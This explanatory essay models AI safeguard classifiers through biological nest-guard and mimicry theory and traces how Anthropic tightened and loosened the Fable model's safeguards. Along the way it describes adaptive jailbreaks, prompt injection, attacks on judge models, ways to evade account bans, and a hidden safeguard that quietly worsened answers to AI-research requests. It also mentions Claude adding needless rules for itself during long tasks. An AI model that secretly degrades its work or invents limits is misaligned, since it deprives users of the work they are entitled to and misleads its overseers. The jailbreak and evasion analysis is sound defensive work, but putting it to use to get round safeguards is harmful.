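Sheehan and Reeve's own game does without bell curves. The operator, the target and the mimic each put effort into influencing whether the operator recognises the target. At equilibrium, the chance that it does is

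1 / (1 + jk)

Here k is the mimic's gain from confusion divided by the target's gain from recognition, and j is how many times more often mimics face such a contest than targets do. Every cuckoo chick faces one, but if only 1 host nest in 10 contains a cuckoo, hosts face one a tenth as often, so j is 10. If the stakes are also equal, k is 1 and the host is right just 9% of the time.

The operator's own stake is missing from the formula because the target saves exactly as much effort as the operator adds. This offset probably doesn't carry over to chatbots. Most users make no effort to prove they are harmless, so they have none to save, and under Sheehan and Reeve's equations, accuracy then rises with the operator's stake. A developer's work on better classifiers should therefore still improve accuracy.

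### The same game in machine learning

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, who looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets the message through. The filter calculates which messages a spammer would have altered this way and classifies them accordingly. In the paper's experiments, this filter did much better than one trained in the ordinary way. But the method assumes that each side knows a great deal about the other, including the penalties for the spammer's changes.

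*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier that announces a rule, after which each person being classified changes their features if a better result is worth the effort or money required. The best rule takes those changes into account. AI developers don't publish their thresholds, and people disagree about whether developers may hide a safeguard altogether. But attackers can learn roughly where a threshold is from which requests the AI refuses.

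Their approach shows how a developer could misread its own logs. If attackers can lower a score by up to one unit but go only just below the threshold, about 37 attacks per million requests would sit right below a threshold of 2.27. Lowering the threshold by 0.01 would appear to stop all 37 while adding only about 300 wrong refusals, so the change would look well worth making. Once the attackers moved down by the same 0.01, it would stop fewer than one attack per million requests.

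In *Why we need ESS signalling theory*, Grafen and Johnstone report a related effect in animals, with tentative numerical results suggesting that signals can form separate clusters when receivers sometimes misperceive them. (An ESS, or evolutionarily stable strategy, is one that no alternative can displace once everyone uses it.) If attackers adapt, their population may likewise stop following a bell curve.

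Legitimate users can adapt too. If everyone learned to phrase requests so that they scored one unit lower, d′ would still be 3, and lowering the threshold by one unit would restore the old error rates. But legitimate users who still phrased requests the old way would now face a 10% chance of a wrong refusal instead of 1.2%. Newcomers and people writing in a second language would probably be over-represented among them.

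A developer can also train attackers and safeguards against each other. *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes a system in which attacking models rewrite harmful requests and guard models try to block them. An attacker gets a higher reward when the guards are less confident that they should block its rewrite, but no reward if the rewrite drifts off topic or gets a harmless answer. Like the multiplier in Lehtonen and Whitehead's model, this rule makes a disguise worthless if it ruins the request. The training also includes borderline but harmless requests to discourage the guards from refusing everything.

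### Repeated attempts

An attacker can try again after a refusal. If each try has a 23% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.23)^n

which is 93% after ten tries. A threshold of 1.5 cuts the chance per try to 6.7%, but an attacker still has a 50% chance after ten tries and a 90% chance after 33.

Real attempts aren't independent. Ten versions of one request have the same subject, so if the first looks very suspicious, the others probably will too. If the scores of an attacker's attempts have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one success in ten is about 67%. If the scores are identical, the chance stays at 23% no matter how many times the attacker tries.

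Learning has the opposite effect. If the attacker learned enough from each refusal to lower the next score by just 0.1, and the tries were otherwise independent, the chance of success within ten would be over 99%. Tries depart furthest from independence once somebody finds a method that works, because that person can reuse and share it. In Anthropic's tests of its older pair of classifiers, the four jailbreaks that got answers to every target question took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the attackers' own estimates. The one that did so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. People who copy a method don't have to spend that time finding it.

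Closing accounts limits the number of tries. If the developer closes an account at the first refusal, an attacker with one account has a 23% chance of getting an attack through before losing it. Closing it at the third refusal raises that to 55%, again assuming that tries are independent. An attacker who can open ten accounts is back to 93% even if each account is closed at the first refusal. How well bans work therefore depends on how hard it is to get a new account, and identity checks may matter more than the number of refusals allowed.

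Bans also affect harmless users. At a wrong-refusal rate of 1.2%, about 11% of people who send 100 harmless requests would get three or more refusals. If the rule counted only three refusals within ten requests, the average harmless user would have about a 1 in 5,700 chance of meeting it in any given ten. But the security and biology professionals from the earlier example, whose harmless requests average a score of 2, would have an 82% chance. An attacker could also avoid the rule by mixing attacks with harmless requests. A sensible developer would treat repeated refusals as a reason to review an account, not as proof of misuse.

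### How well do defences hold up?

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, so they learn little about how it handles an adaptive attacker, who changes the request after seeing how the safeguard responds. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some of the defences were designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email.

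Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although their originally reported failure rates were mostly near zero. Against two defences that relied on special prompts, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario they tried.

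This is strong evidence that tests on fixed attacks are misleading. It doesn't show how often real attackers succeed, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks large amounts of computing power and asked whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. They also warn against comparing the defences, since they tested them on different benchmarks.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, measured how adaptive attacks affect detectors that read a model's internal activity. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, then attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. One existing detector caught only about 4% of the attacks on one model and almost none on another. It flagged attacks no more often than harmless prompts, so its d′ had fallen to roughly zero.

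Zhang and colleagues report that their detector still caught 85% of adaptive attacks. It tracks how a prompt's internal representation changes from layer to layer instead of checking it at one point. If it still flagged 5% of harmless prompts, its d′ under attack was about 2.7. On a different model, it caught 95% of ordinary jailbreaks while flagging 5% of harmless prompts, a d′ of 3.3. Both models were small and old, and Zhang and colleagues designed the adaptive attack themselves. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong when their developers tested them.

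Several 2026 defences against prompt injection have been tested against adaptive attacks, which is an improvement. *SpanGuard* (2026) reports that its defence remained highly resistant to two kinds of automated search modelled on Nasr and colleagues' work. The defence judges blocks of incoming text separately, so an attacker has to get a block past it while still achieving the original aim.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) shows how uneven the protection can be. It tested its guard for AI agents against attackers who had three rounds to adapt, which is far less effort than Nasr and colleagues allowed. The guard cut the success rate of privacy attacks from 43.3% without a guard to 8.3%, but it cut the rate for attacks on the integrity of a task's specification only from 53.3% to 43.3%. An overall average would have hidden that weakness.

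Some newer defences monitor an agent's actions instead of judging the text it reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing them against attackers who know the rules, and says that nobody yet knows whether they will do better than earlier defences. They may have an advantage because an attacker can reword a request freely but still needs the agent to take a particular action.

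Software repairs show a similar pattern when the attacker can study the fix. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing programs. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code, at least once after a test had confirmed that the original attack no longer worked. The rounds were part of continuing sessions, so they aren't independent trials, and repairing a program is different from refusing a request. But a developer that blocks a known jailbreak and tests only that jailbreak could also miss others that still work.

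### What a disguise costs the attacker

Lehtonen and Whitehead's model suggests that the receiver's prospects depend on how much a mimic loses by mimicking. Much of what a jailbreaker loses is answer quality. Anthropic measured this loss by giving Claude Opus 4 the multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond under two disguises that attackers had used. The model got 74.2% right without a disguise, 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other.

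Guessing would get about 25%, since each question has four options. The first disguise preserved about half of the model's accuracy above that baseline, and the second only 15%. An attacker who needs several correct answers in a row loses even more. If answers were independent, the chance of getting five right in a row would fall from 22% with no disguise to 3% with the first.

In the running example, a disguise that lowers the score by one unit raises an attack's chance of success from 23% to 60%. The disguise is worth using only if the disguised answer is at least 38% as useful to the attacker as a normal one. If usefulness fell as much as those test results did, the first disguise would be worth using and the second wouldn't. That assumption is doubtful, because a multiple-choice score is a poor measure of how much an answer would help somebody make a weapon.

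Anthropic finds the difference between the two disguises worrying because it suggests attackers can probably find new disguises that preserve more of the model's ability. A developer shouldn't treat 15% or even 50% as a permanent limit.

Biologists ask a related question: why are so many mimics poor copies? One explanation is that accurate mimicry has disadvantages. But *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, a review of 11 hypotheses, finds the most support for the idea that a rough copy may work as well as a perfect one, so natural selection doesn't favour further improvement. The review leaves the question open because the hypotheses have been tested thoroughly in only a few species.

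If jailbreakers behave similarly, they stop improving a disguise once it works. The disguises in a developer's logs then reflect the effort needed to get past the current threshold, not the best that attackers could do. If the developer tightens the threshold, attackers may respond with better disguises, and a forecast based on old attack scores would overestimate how many attacks the new setting will stop.

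### Can strictness reduce the number of attacks?

In the standard formula, the attack rate does not depend on the safeguard. Two of Reeve's versions, including the one about robbers, are frequency-dependent, meaning that the guard's payoff depends on what others do. If robbers go where they are most likely to succeed, a stricter guard may face fewer of them. According to Scharf and colleagues, biologists have rarely tested these versions directly.

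A simple calculation, not Reeve's own, shows how deterrence would change the best threshold. Suppose the number of attacks is proportional to the share that gets through. At a threshold of 2.27 there are still 100 attacks per million requests, but halving the miss rate would halve the number of attacks. A stricter threshold would therefore reduce both the number of attacks and the share that succeeds.

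| | Ignoring deterrence | Allowing for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 2.27 | 2.11 |
| Attacks per million requests | 100 | 80 |
| Missed attacks per million requests | 23 | 15 |
| Wrong refusals | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Total loss per million requests | 34,900 | 32,400 |

A developer that doesn't realise its stricter threshold is deterring attackers could undo the effect. It would count 80 attacks per million instead of 100, put that figure into the standard formula and get a looser threshold of 2.34. Attackers would return as the threshold loosened, and if the developer kept recalculating, the threshold would settle back at 2.27. An unusually low attack rate may be a result of the safeguard's strictness rather than a reason to relax it.

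It is unclear how much a chatbot's refusals deter attackers. *Shibboleth*, which simulates mimics and the individuals trying to detect them, notes that the penalty for being found out varies between societies and that earlier models of mimicry assumed it was low. It usually is low for an attacker using a chatbot, who loses a minute to a refusal and can try again. A harsher penalty, such as losing a verified account, would deter more, but only if the developer can connect the request to a person.

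A deterred attacker may also go elsewhere, as a robber bee turned away from one hive can try the next. The developer would then record fewer attacks partly because some had moved to other developers' systems.

### Interfering with the guard

An intruder can use a disguise to change what the guard perceives, but it can also interfere with the guard's ability to judge. Scharf and colleagues describe a study by Lorenzi of the paper wasp *Polistes biglumis*, whose nests a related species invades. Wasps in parasitised colonies meet more outsiders, so Reeve's model predicts that they will become stricter and make fewer acceptance errors. Instead, they made more acceptance and rejection errors.

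A change of threshold alone can't explain this, so d′ must have fallen, at least in the simple model. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasites may be manipulating the workers' recognition system, and that acceptance threshold models should include manipulation. Alternatively, a parasite living in the nest may make the colony's odour more variable, which would make recognition harder even if the workers' judgement were unaffected.

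Cuckoo chicks may also use manipulation. Many look nothing like the host's young, and Sheehan and Reeve note that some parasitic chicks exploit the host's responses in other ways. A common cuckoo chick has usually thrown out the host's eggs by the time the host is feeding it, so the host has no chick of its own to compare it with.

The closest AI counterpart is an attack on the safeguard's judgement, such as text that gets a judge model to apply different rules, or corrupted examples in a classifier's training data. An attacker could also send false complaints about wrong refusals to get the developer to loosen the threshold. These attacks need different remedies. Retuning the threshold won't repair a judge model that has started following an attacker's instructions, and retraining a classifier on corrupted data may make it worse.

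Developers can use Lorenzi's result to notice the problem. If missed attacks and wrong refusals both rise on a fixed set of test requests, the developer should look for the cause before moving the threshold. The test set has to stay fixed because disguised attacks in new traffic would also lower d′, even if nobody had changed the safeguard.

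## What happened when a developer tightened its safeguards and then retrained them?

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic released three versions of a model called Claude Fable and changed its safeguards five times after the first launch. The company started with very strict safeguards, tightened them further after outsiders found a bypass, and then cut the number of blocked requests in three steps. It published a fair amount about how it made each change, but much less about how many attacks got through afterwards.

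### A wide margin at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which went only to a small group of trusted organisations. Anthropic believed the model was good enough at hacking and research biology to seriously help malicious users. Fable's classifiers therefore screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers to train a rival. When a request was flagged, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the service told the user.

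At launch, Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the rate per request was lower. If every session had 20 independent requests, a 5% session rate would mean the safeguards flagged about 1 request in 390.

Rates for individual users differed widely from that average, because most biology and chemistry requests fell back. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that a journalist asked the model "What is protein?" the day after launch and got a downgrade. The question worked normally by the time the article appeared. SC Media reported similar complaints from security researchers. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said Fable rejected tasks as innocent as reading a blog post, and Matt Suiche said that asking it to "write secure code"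 set off the safeguards.

Much of this was deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin is partly meant to protect against jailbreaks. In the running example, a one-unit margin offsets a disguise that lowers an attack's score by one unit, but the safeguard then flags 10% of harmless requests. A weak jailbreak may then get an attacker into the margin, where nearly everything is harmless, but not to the dangerous material beyond it.

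Anthropic defends the wide margin by saying that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. A strict release may well be better for users than none, since a model that won't discuss biology is still useful to a programmer. But nobody can attack an unreleased model, so the argument also depends on the strict classifiers catching attacks.

### The hidden safeguard

Under one safeguard, unlike the others, Fable would give subtly worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of the system card, the technical report that accompanied the model. Understanding AI reports that critics feared the policy would stop academics from testing the model properly. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned".

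Anthropic backed down late on 10 June and said flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can be "targeted more narrowly", which let it ship quickly with very few false positives. The company said it had made the wrong tradeoff and apologised.

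The reasoning is sound as far as attackers are concerned, because they learn from a refusal which wording failed but may not notice a poor answer. If a visible safeguard needs the one-unit margin and a hidden one doesn't, the visible one diverts 10% of harmless requests and the hidden one spoils 1.2%.

Each hidden mistake may do more harm, though. The visible safeguard makes nearly nine times as many mistakes, so if a visible fallback is a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, the hidden safeguard does less total harm only if a secretly worsened answer is less than about 90% as bad as a refusal. Such an answer is probably worse than a refusal, since the user may build on it for days and has no reason to rephrase the question or try another model. On these assumptions, the visible safeguard is better for legitimate users.

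The calculation also leaves out users whom the hidden safeguard never flags. Once they know that such a safeguard exists, they can't tell whether a bad answer is an ordinary error or an effect of the safeguard. In late November, more than five months after the reversal, users complained that Claude was sabotaging long machine-learning projects. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work, admitted that keeping the June limits secret had been a mistake, and blamed part of the trouble on excessive caution. During a long task, Claude may write extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this behavior in Claude Opus 5.5 and in its own internal work.

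One startup founder had already built a tool to keep his work away from Claude, according to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*. Another founder, Drew Breunig, said that asking a chatbot about its own behaviour proves nothing, because it nearly always apologises. But he also thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the forefront of AI. The complaints are poor evidence of sabotage, but they do suggest that two days of hidden degradation can change how people interpret a model's mistakes for months.

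By then Anthropic had also found a way to limit AI research without a classifier. Help Net Security reports that while training Fable 5.2, the company held back the model's gains in skills such as improving language-model architectures, leaving it roughly level with Opus 5.5 in those areas. This method has no threshold for attackers to probe and causes no wrong refusals. But every user misses out on those gains, as if the service sent all requests on those subjects to a weaker model.

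### The reported bypass

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals but couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

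Anthropic's own tests suggested that the breach was minor. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If those results are right, the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

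The response kept Fable unavailable until 1 July, so every harmless request to it went unanswered for nearly three weeks. A developer's cost ratio may therefore have to include how governments will react to a missed attack, even one that does little direct harm. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

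Fable came back with a retrained cyber classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) adds that Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks.

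The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic had already studied, so it is weak evidence about how the classifier would handle an attacker who adapts.

### Three rounds of loosening

The first reduction came on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's list of allowed and forbidden content to spell out harmless uses in detail. The company consulted internal and external experts, produced new training examples from the list and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and school biology, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

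Fable 5.1 followed in September with changes to the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives and about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of the programming tool Claude Code. These are different measures, because some interventions stop real attacks. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let Fable look for software vulnerabilities. It still couldn't write exploits for them, test a system by breaking into it or scan compiled programs for flaws.

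Anthropic had commercial reasons to loosen the safeguards. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

The third reduction came on 9 November with Fable 5.2. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down 60% and biology blocks down 40%.

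If the successive cuts compound, biology blocks ended about 91% below their level at launch, and cyber blocks about 84% below their level just before Fable 5.1. The cyber figure overstates the drop since launch, because its starting point presumably included the extra false alarms from July. Anthropic hasn't said how many there were. If the July classifier had doubled cyber blocks, they would have ended about 68% below their level at launch.

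### Three ways to block fewer requests

A developer can reduce blocks by raising the threshold, by retraining the classifier to separate attacks from harmless requests better, or by allowing something it used to forbid. The first two can look identical to users. The table applies an 85% cut in blocks to the running example, using the version in which flagged requests fall back to a weaker model that gives attackers nothing useful.

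| | d′ | Threshold | Harmless requests diverted | Missed attacks | Total loss per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 3 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13,400 |
| Threshold raised, same classifier | 3 | 2.33 | 1.0% | 25% | 26,000 |
| Classifier retrained, misses held constant | 3.83 | 2.33 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 7,700 |

Users would experience the same improvement in both cases. But raising the threshold alone would nearly quadruple the missed attacks and double the total loss, while retraining would cut the loss by more than 40%. Fewer blocks are therefore evidence of better separability only if missed attacks didn't rise.

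Redefinition is harder to show in a table like this because it changes what counts as an attack. Suppose half of Fable 5's cyber blocks had involved requests to find vulnerabilities. Allowing all those requests would remove 50 of every 100 blocks, so better classification would need to remove only 10 of the other 50 to reach a 60% reduction. If only a tenth had involved such requests, better classification would need to remove 50 of the other 90. Anthropic hasn't published the split, so the 60% reduction could have come mostly from a change of policy or mostly from a better classifier.

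Anthropic now allows requests to look for flaws in code, so a criminal's use of Fable 5.1 to search a company's code for them no longer counts as a missed attack. The measured rate of missed attacks could stay the same, or even fall, while criminals got more help than before.

The redefinition may still be right, because defenders have to find vulnerabilities to fix them, and a refusal does little good if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Apart from the exploit code, most of what the Amazon researchers got from Fable in June seems to be the kind of thing Fable 5.1 allows. Anthropic's tests that month support this decision, but they covered only the flaws in one report. By November, an unnamed security firm had told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs found by Mythos 5.2 had been missed by every other frontier model it tried. If Fable 5.2 can find such bugs too, letting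 it search for them gives attackers help they couldn't easily get from another model.

The actual changes mix all three kinds:

| Change | Threshold | Separability | What is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, June | Very strict | Starting point | Most biology and chemistry, and a wide range of cyber tasks |
| New cyber classifier, July | Probably stricter | Higher for one known technique, otherwise unknown | Apparently unchanged |
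| Biology update, August | Looser | Higher, according to Anthropic | Narrower |
| Fable 5.1, September | Unknown | Higher, according to Anthropic | Narrower: vulnerability discovery allowed |
| Fable 5.2, November | Unknown | Higher, if robustness held | Unknown |

The July classifier is the hardest to categorize. Retraining raised the scores of attacks that used the reported technique, but evidently also raised the scores of some harmless coding requests. Overall, the classifier may have become better or worse at distinguishing harmful cyber requests from harmless ones.

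The table omits the decision to make the hidden safeguard visible. It changed what attackers and users could learn from being flagged, so it doesn't belong with these other kinds of change.

### Did more attacks get through?

We can't tell from the number of blocks whether the safeguard still catches attacks. Before the cut in the running example, it blocks about 66,800 harmless requests and 93 attacks per million requests. If it let all 93 attacks through, total blocks would fall by only 0.14%.

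The number of blocks can also fall because the users have changed. A biologist who gives up on Fable, or who gets access to Mythos through a verification programme, no longer triggers blocks on Fable. Unless Anthropic ran the old and new classifiers on the same traffic, some of each reduction could have come from people leaving.

Most of the evidence on missed attacks comes from Anthropic or testers it engaged, and it was most detailed at launch. By then, neither a bounty programme of over 1,000 hours nor the outside testers had found a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. An unnamed partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests.

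A fair number of attacks could still succeed despite these results. If the chance of finding a universal jailbreak were the same in every hour of testing, finding none in 1,000 hours would still be compatible with an average of one every 330 hours or so. Attackers worldwide could easily put in that much time. The Amazon report reached the government within three days of the launch, though Anthropic says the technique it described was far from universal.

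For the July classifier, Anthropic says that researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The centre's opinion is valuable because the centre doesn't sell the model, but this account of its opinion comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic provided less evidence of robustness as it loosened the safeguards. In August, it said only that it had checked that the biology classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content. In September, it reported that its own tests, two outside organisations and automated testing by the firm Gray Swan had found no "critical-severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Neither announcement includes a missed-attack rate to compare with the fall in blocks. The measure also changed from universal jailbreaks in June to critical-severity ones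 in September, so finding none either time doesn't show that robustness stayed the same.

There was also one fewer independent check in September. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the AI Security Institute, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of the company's models, according to a headline that appeared alongside ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'*.

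The institute returned for the November release and tested the underlying model, as did two other groups, Frontier Design and METR. Testing the model doesn't necessarily cover Fable's classifiers, and the statement that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's comes from Anthropic. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi notes "some noticeable slippage" in the card's measures of safeguards and harmlessness. He isn't worried, because most of the rates are still very high and he suspects the model is often right where the scoring marks it wrong. He could be correct, but the slippage is awkward for a release that blocks less than half as much as the one before.

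Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1, is more capable in chemistry and biology than Mythos 5, though still below its next risk tier. A more capable model makes each missed attack worse, which lowers the best threshold. Loosening the safeguards at the same time makes sense only if the classifier improved enough to outweigh this, attacks turned out to be rarer than expected, or the launch settings were too strict.

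Anthropic admitted the last of these in June, when it said the safeguards were stricter than would be ideal. A classifier that blocks "What is protein?" can be loosened a lot before it lets through anything that would help someone make a weapon, so the August change looks fairly safe whether it came from a better classifier or a looser threshold. The cyber reductions are harder to judge, because the newly allowed requests are much closer to the ones Anthropic still wants to block.

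A convincing test would run the same attacks against the old and new safeguards, give human attackers equal time with each, and count successes by the old definition of what is forbidden. Anthropic's January paper on classifiers came close to this by listing vulnerabilities per thousand attack queries next to refusal rates. The same two figures for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 would settle most of the question.

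### How animals make similar changes

Animals also change their discrimination in several ways, and moving the threshold is usually the fastest. The honeybee guards in Sheffield became stricter within 15 minutes, but they also turned away more nestmates. The July classifier took Anthropic over two weeks and had a similar side effect. Guards in Florida relaxed over several weeks as robbing died away, whereas Anthropic later loosened Fable's safeguards without claiming that attacks had become rarer.

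Retraining is more like learning within a lifetime. A bird in its second season may know the range of its own eggs better than in its first, so it can accept an odd-looking egg of its own without accepting more foreign ones. The August update did the same for biology by giving the classifier a more detailed picture of harmless questions.

Evolution is slower still, but it can change the cues themselves, for instance by making a host's eggs easier to tell from a cuckoo's. A developer can't change its users' requests this way, but it can ask users for better cues, such as a verified identity. Anthropic did this in months rather than generations.

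Redefinition has a rough counterpart in birds. A cuckoo's egg never becomes the warbler's own, but hosts sometimes seem to recognise a foreign egg and keep it anyway, perhaps because throwing it out is too risky. Similarly, when Anthropic decided to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, the classifier may still have detected such requests as well as before, but the company no longer thought blocking them was worthwhile.

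## Where does the comparison with animals break down?

The comparison could fail because Reeve's model describes animals badly, or because a company that runs a chatbot differs from a nest guard in ways the model leaves out.

### How firm is the biology?

Scharf and colleagues found 361 papers that cited Reeve's model between February 1990 and August 2019. Only 45 of them drew a prediction from the model and tested it. The results agreed with the prediction in 79.5% of those papers, partly agreed in 11.4% and disagreed in 9.1%. (The percentages fit 44 papers, not 45: 35 that agreed, 5 that partly agreed and 4 that disagreed.)

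The record is good but covers a narrow range of cases. About 77% of the tests concerned the plain guard, the version closest to an AI safeguard, so the basic threshold rule has the best support. Only ten or so papers tested the other versions, which leaves little evidence about the robber and usurper cases that matter for deterrence and for catastrophic weapons.

Many of the tests also didn't isolate the threshold as cleanly as the model does. Only 41% involved a change of threshold alone. In 43%, the cues changed too, so the animals may have accepted more newcomers partly because the newcomers looked or smelled different.

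Scharf and colleagues say the samples in each category of their review were too small for a formal meta-analysis. A simple count gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one and leaves out any failed tests that nobody published. Reeve also helped write the review, which evaluates his own model.

One of the failures involved the superb lyrebird, an Australian bird that mimics other species, including the grey shrike-thrush. In an experiment by Dalziell and Magrath, shrike-thrushes accepted more imitations when they didn't also hear the lyrebird's own songs. Under Reeve's model, they should then also have rejected fewer real shrike-thrush songs, but they didn't. The lyrebird's own songs may have served as extra evidence, making the imitation easier to recognise without moving the threshold.

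Another failure involved a stingless bee, *Tetragonisca angustula*. Researchers moved resin between hives to find out whether guards use its odour to recognise nestmates. In some hives the guards rejected more nestmates without accepting fewer intruders, and in others they accepted more intruders without rejecting fewer nestmates. If one error rises and the other stays the same, d′ has fallen, at least in the simple model. But acceptance rates varied a lot between the six hives, so there may be another explanation.

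A change in d′ can explain both results, but only after the fact. Researchers could explain away almost any failure this way unless they measure both error rates and say beforehand which changes they expect.

Another problem is that observers who expect nestmates to get along apparently overlook some of their fights. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* (van Wilgenburg and Elgar, 2013) surveyed 79 ant experiments and found that only 29% were described as blind, meaning that the observer didn't know which colony each ant came from. Among the experiments that allowed the comparison, 73% of the blind ones reported aggression between nestmates, compared with 21% of the rest.

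Van Wilgenburg and Elgar also compared how much more aggressive ants were towards outsiders than towards nestmates. The average difference was 1.38 standard deviations in blind experiments and 2.76 in non-blind ones. This measure resembles d′, so observers' knowledge of which ants were nestmates may have doubled the ants' apparent ability to tell them from outsiders.

The bias matters less when measuring a shift in the threshold, because a constant bias would affect the results before and after equally. It could still matter if the observer expected the shift. In the Sheffield honeybee experiment, the observer didn't know where each bee came from, but could presumably see whether robbing was under way.

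The biological evidence therefore supports claims about which way a nest guard's threshold moves, but it is too uncertain to give developers error rates to use as targets.

### Who pays for the errors?

A reed warbler that raises a cuckoo usually loses its brood, and one that throws out its own egg loses a chick. Both mistakes reduce the number of young the bird itself leaves, so nobody has to decide how to weigh one against the other. When an AI developer makes a mistake, the refused user or the victim of an attack bears much of the harm, and the developer decides how to weigh those harms against each other.

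Suppose that the true cost ratio is 1,000, as in the running example, but the developer considers only the harm that comes back to it. The ratio it acts on is then

K × (its share of the harm from missed attacks) / (its share of the harm from wrong refusals)

The last column of the table counts everyone's losses, in units of one wrong refusal.

| Developer's share of harm from missed attacks | Developer's share of harm from wrong refusals | Cost ratio it acts on | Threshold | Total loss per million requests |
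|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 2.27 | 34,900 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 2.27 | 34,900 |
| 10% | 50% | 200 | 2.80 | 44,800 |
| 50% | 5% | 10,000 | 1.50 | 73,500 |

A developer that bears a tenth of both harms still chooses the right threshold, because the ratio between the harms is unchanged. But it has too little reason to improve the classifier. Raising d′ from 3 to 4 would reduce total harm by 22,200 units per million requests, and the developer would receive only a tenth of that benefit. If the developer bears a larger share of one harm than the other, its threshold is also distorted, which can make the safeguard too lenient or too strict.

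The developer has some financial reason to avoid wrong refusals, because refused users may cancel. But it loses the same subscription whether the refused question was trivial or mattered to a patient's treatment. An attacker who gets past the safeguards is still a paying customer, so a missed attack doesn't reduce revenue unless somebody finds out about it.

A developer's reputation depends on which errors become public. A screenshot of a chatbot refusing to explain protein spreads easily, but the public doesn't hear about a biologist who drops a line of research. A missed attack can do great damage to the developer's reputation, but only if someone traces the harm back to the chatbot.

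Courts could make developers pay for the harm they cause, but victims would have to show that a particular answer contributed to it. A company also can't pay more than it is worth, so if one worth $100 billion helped cause $1 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of it.

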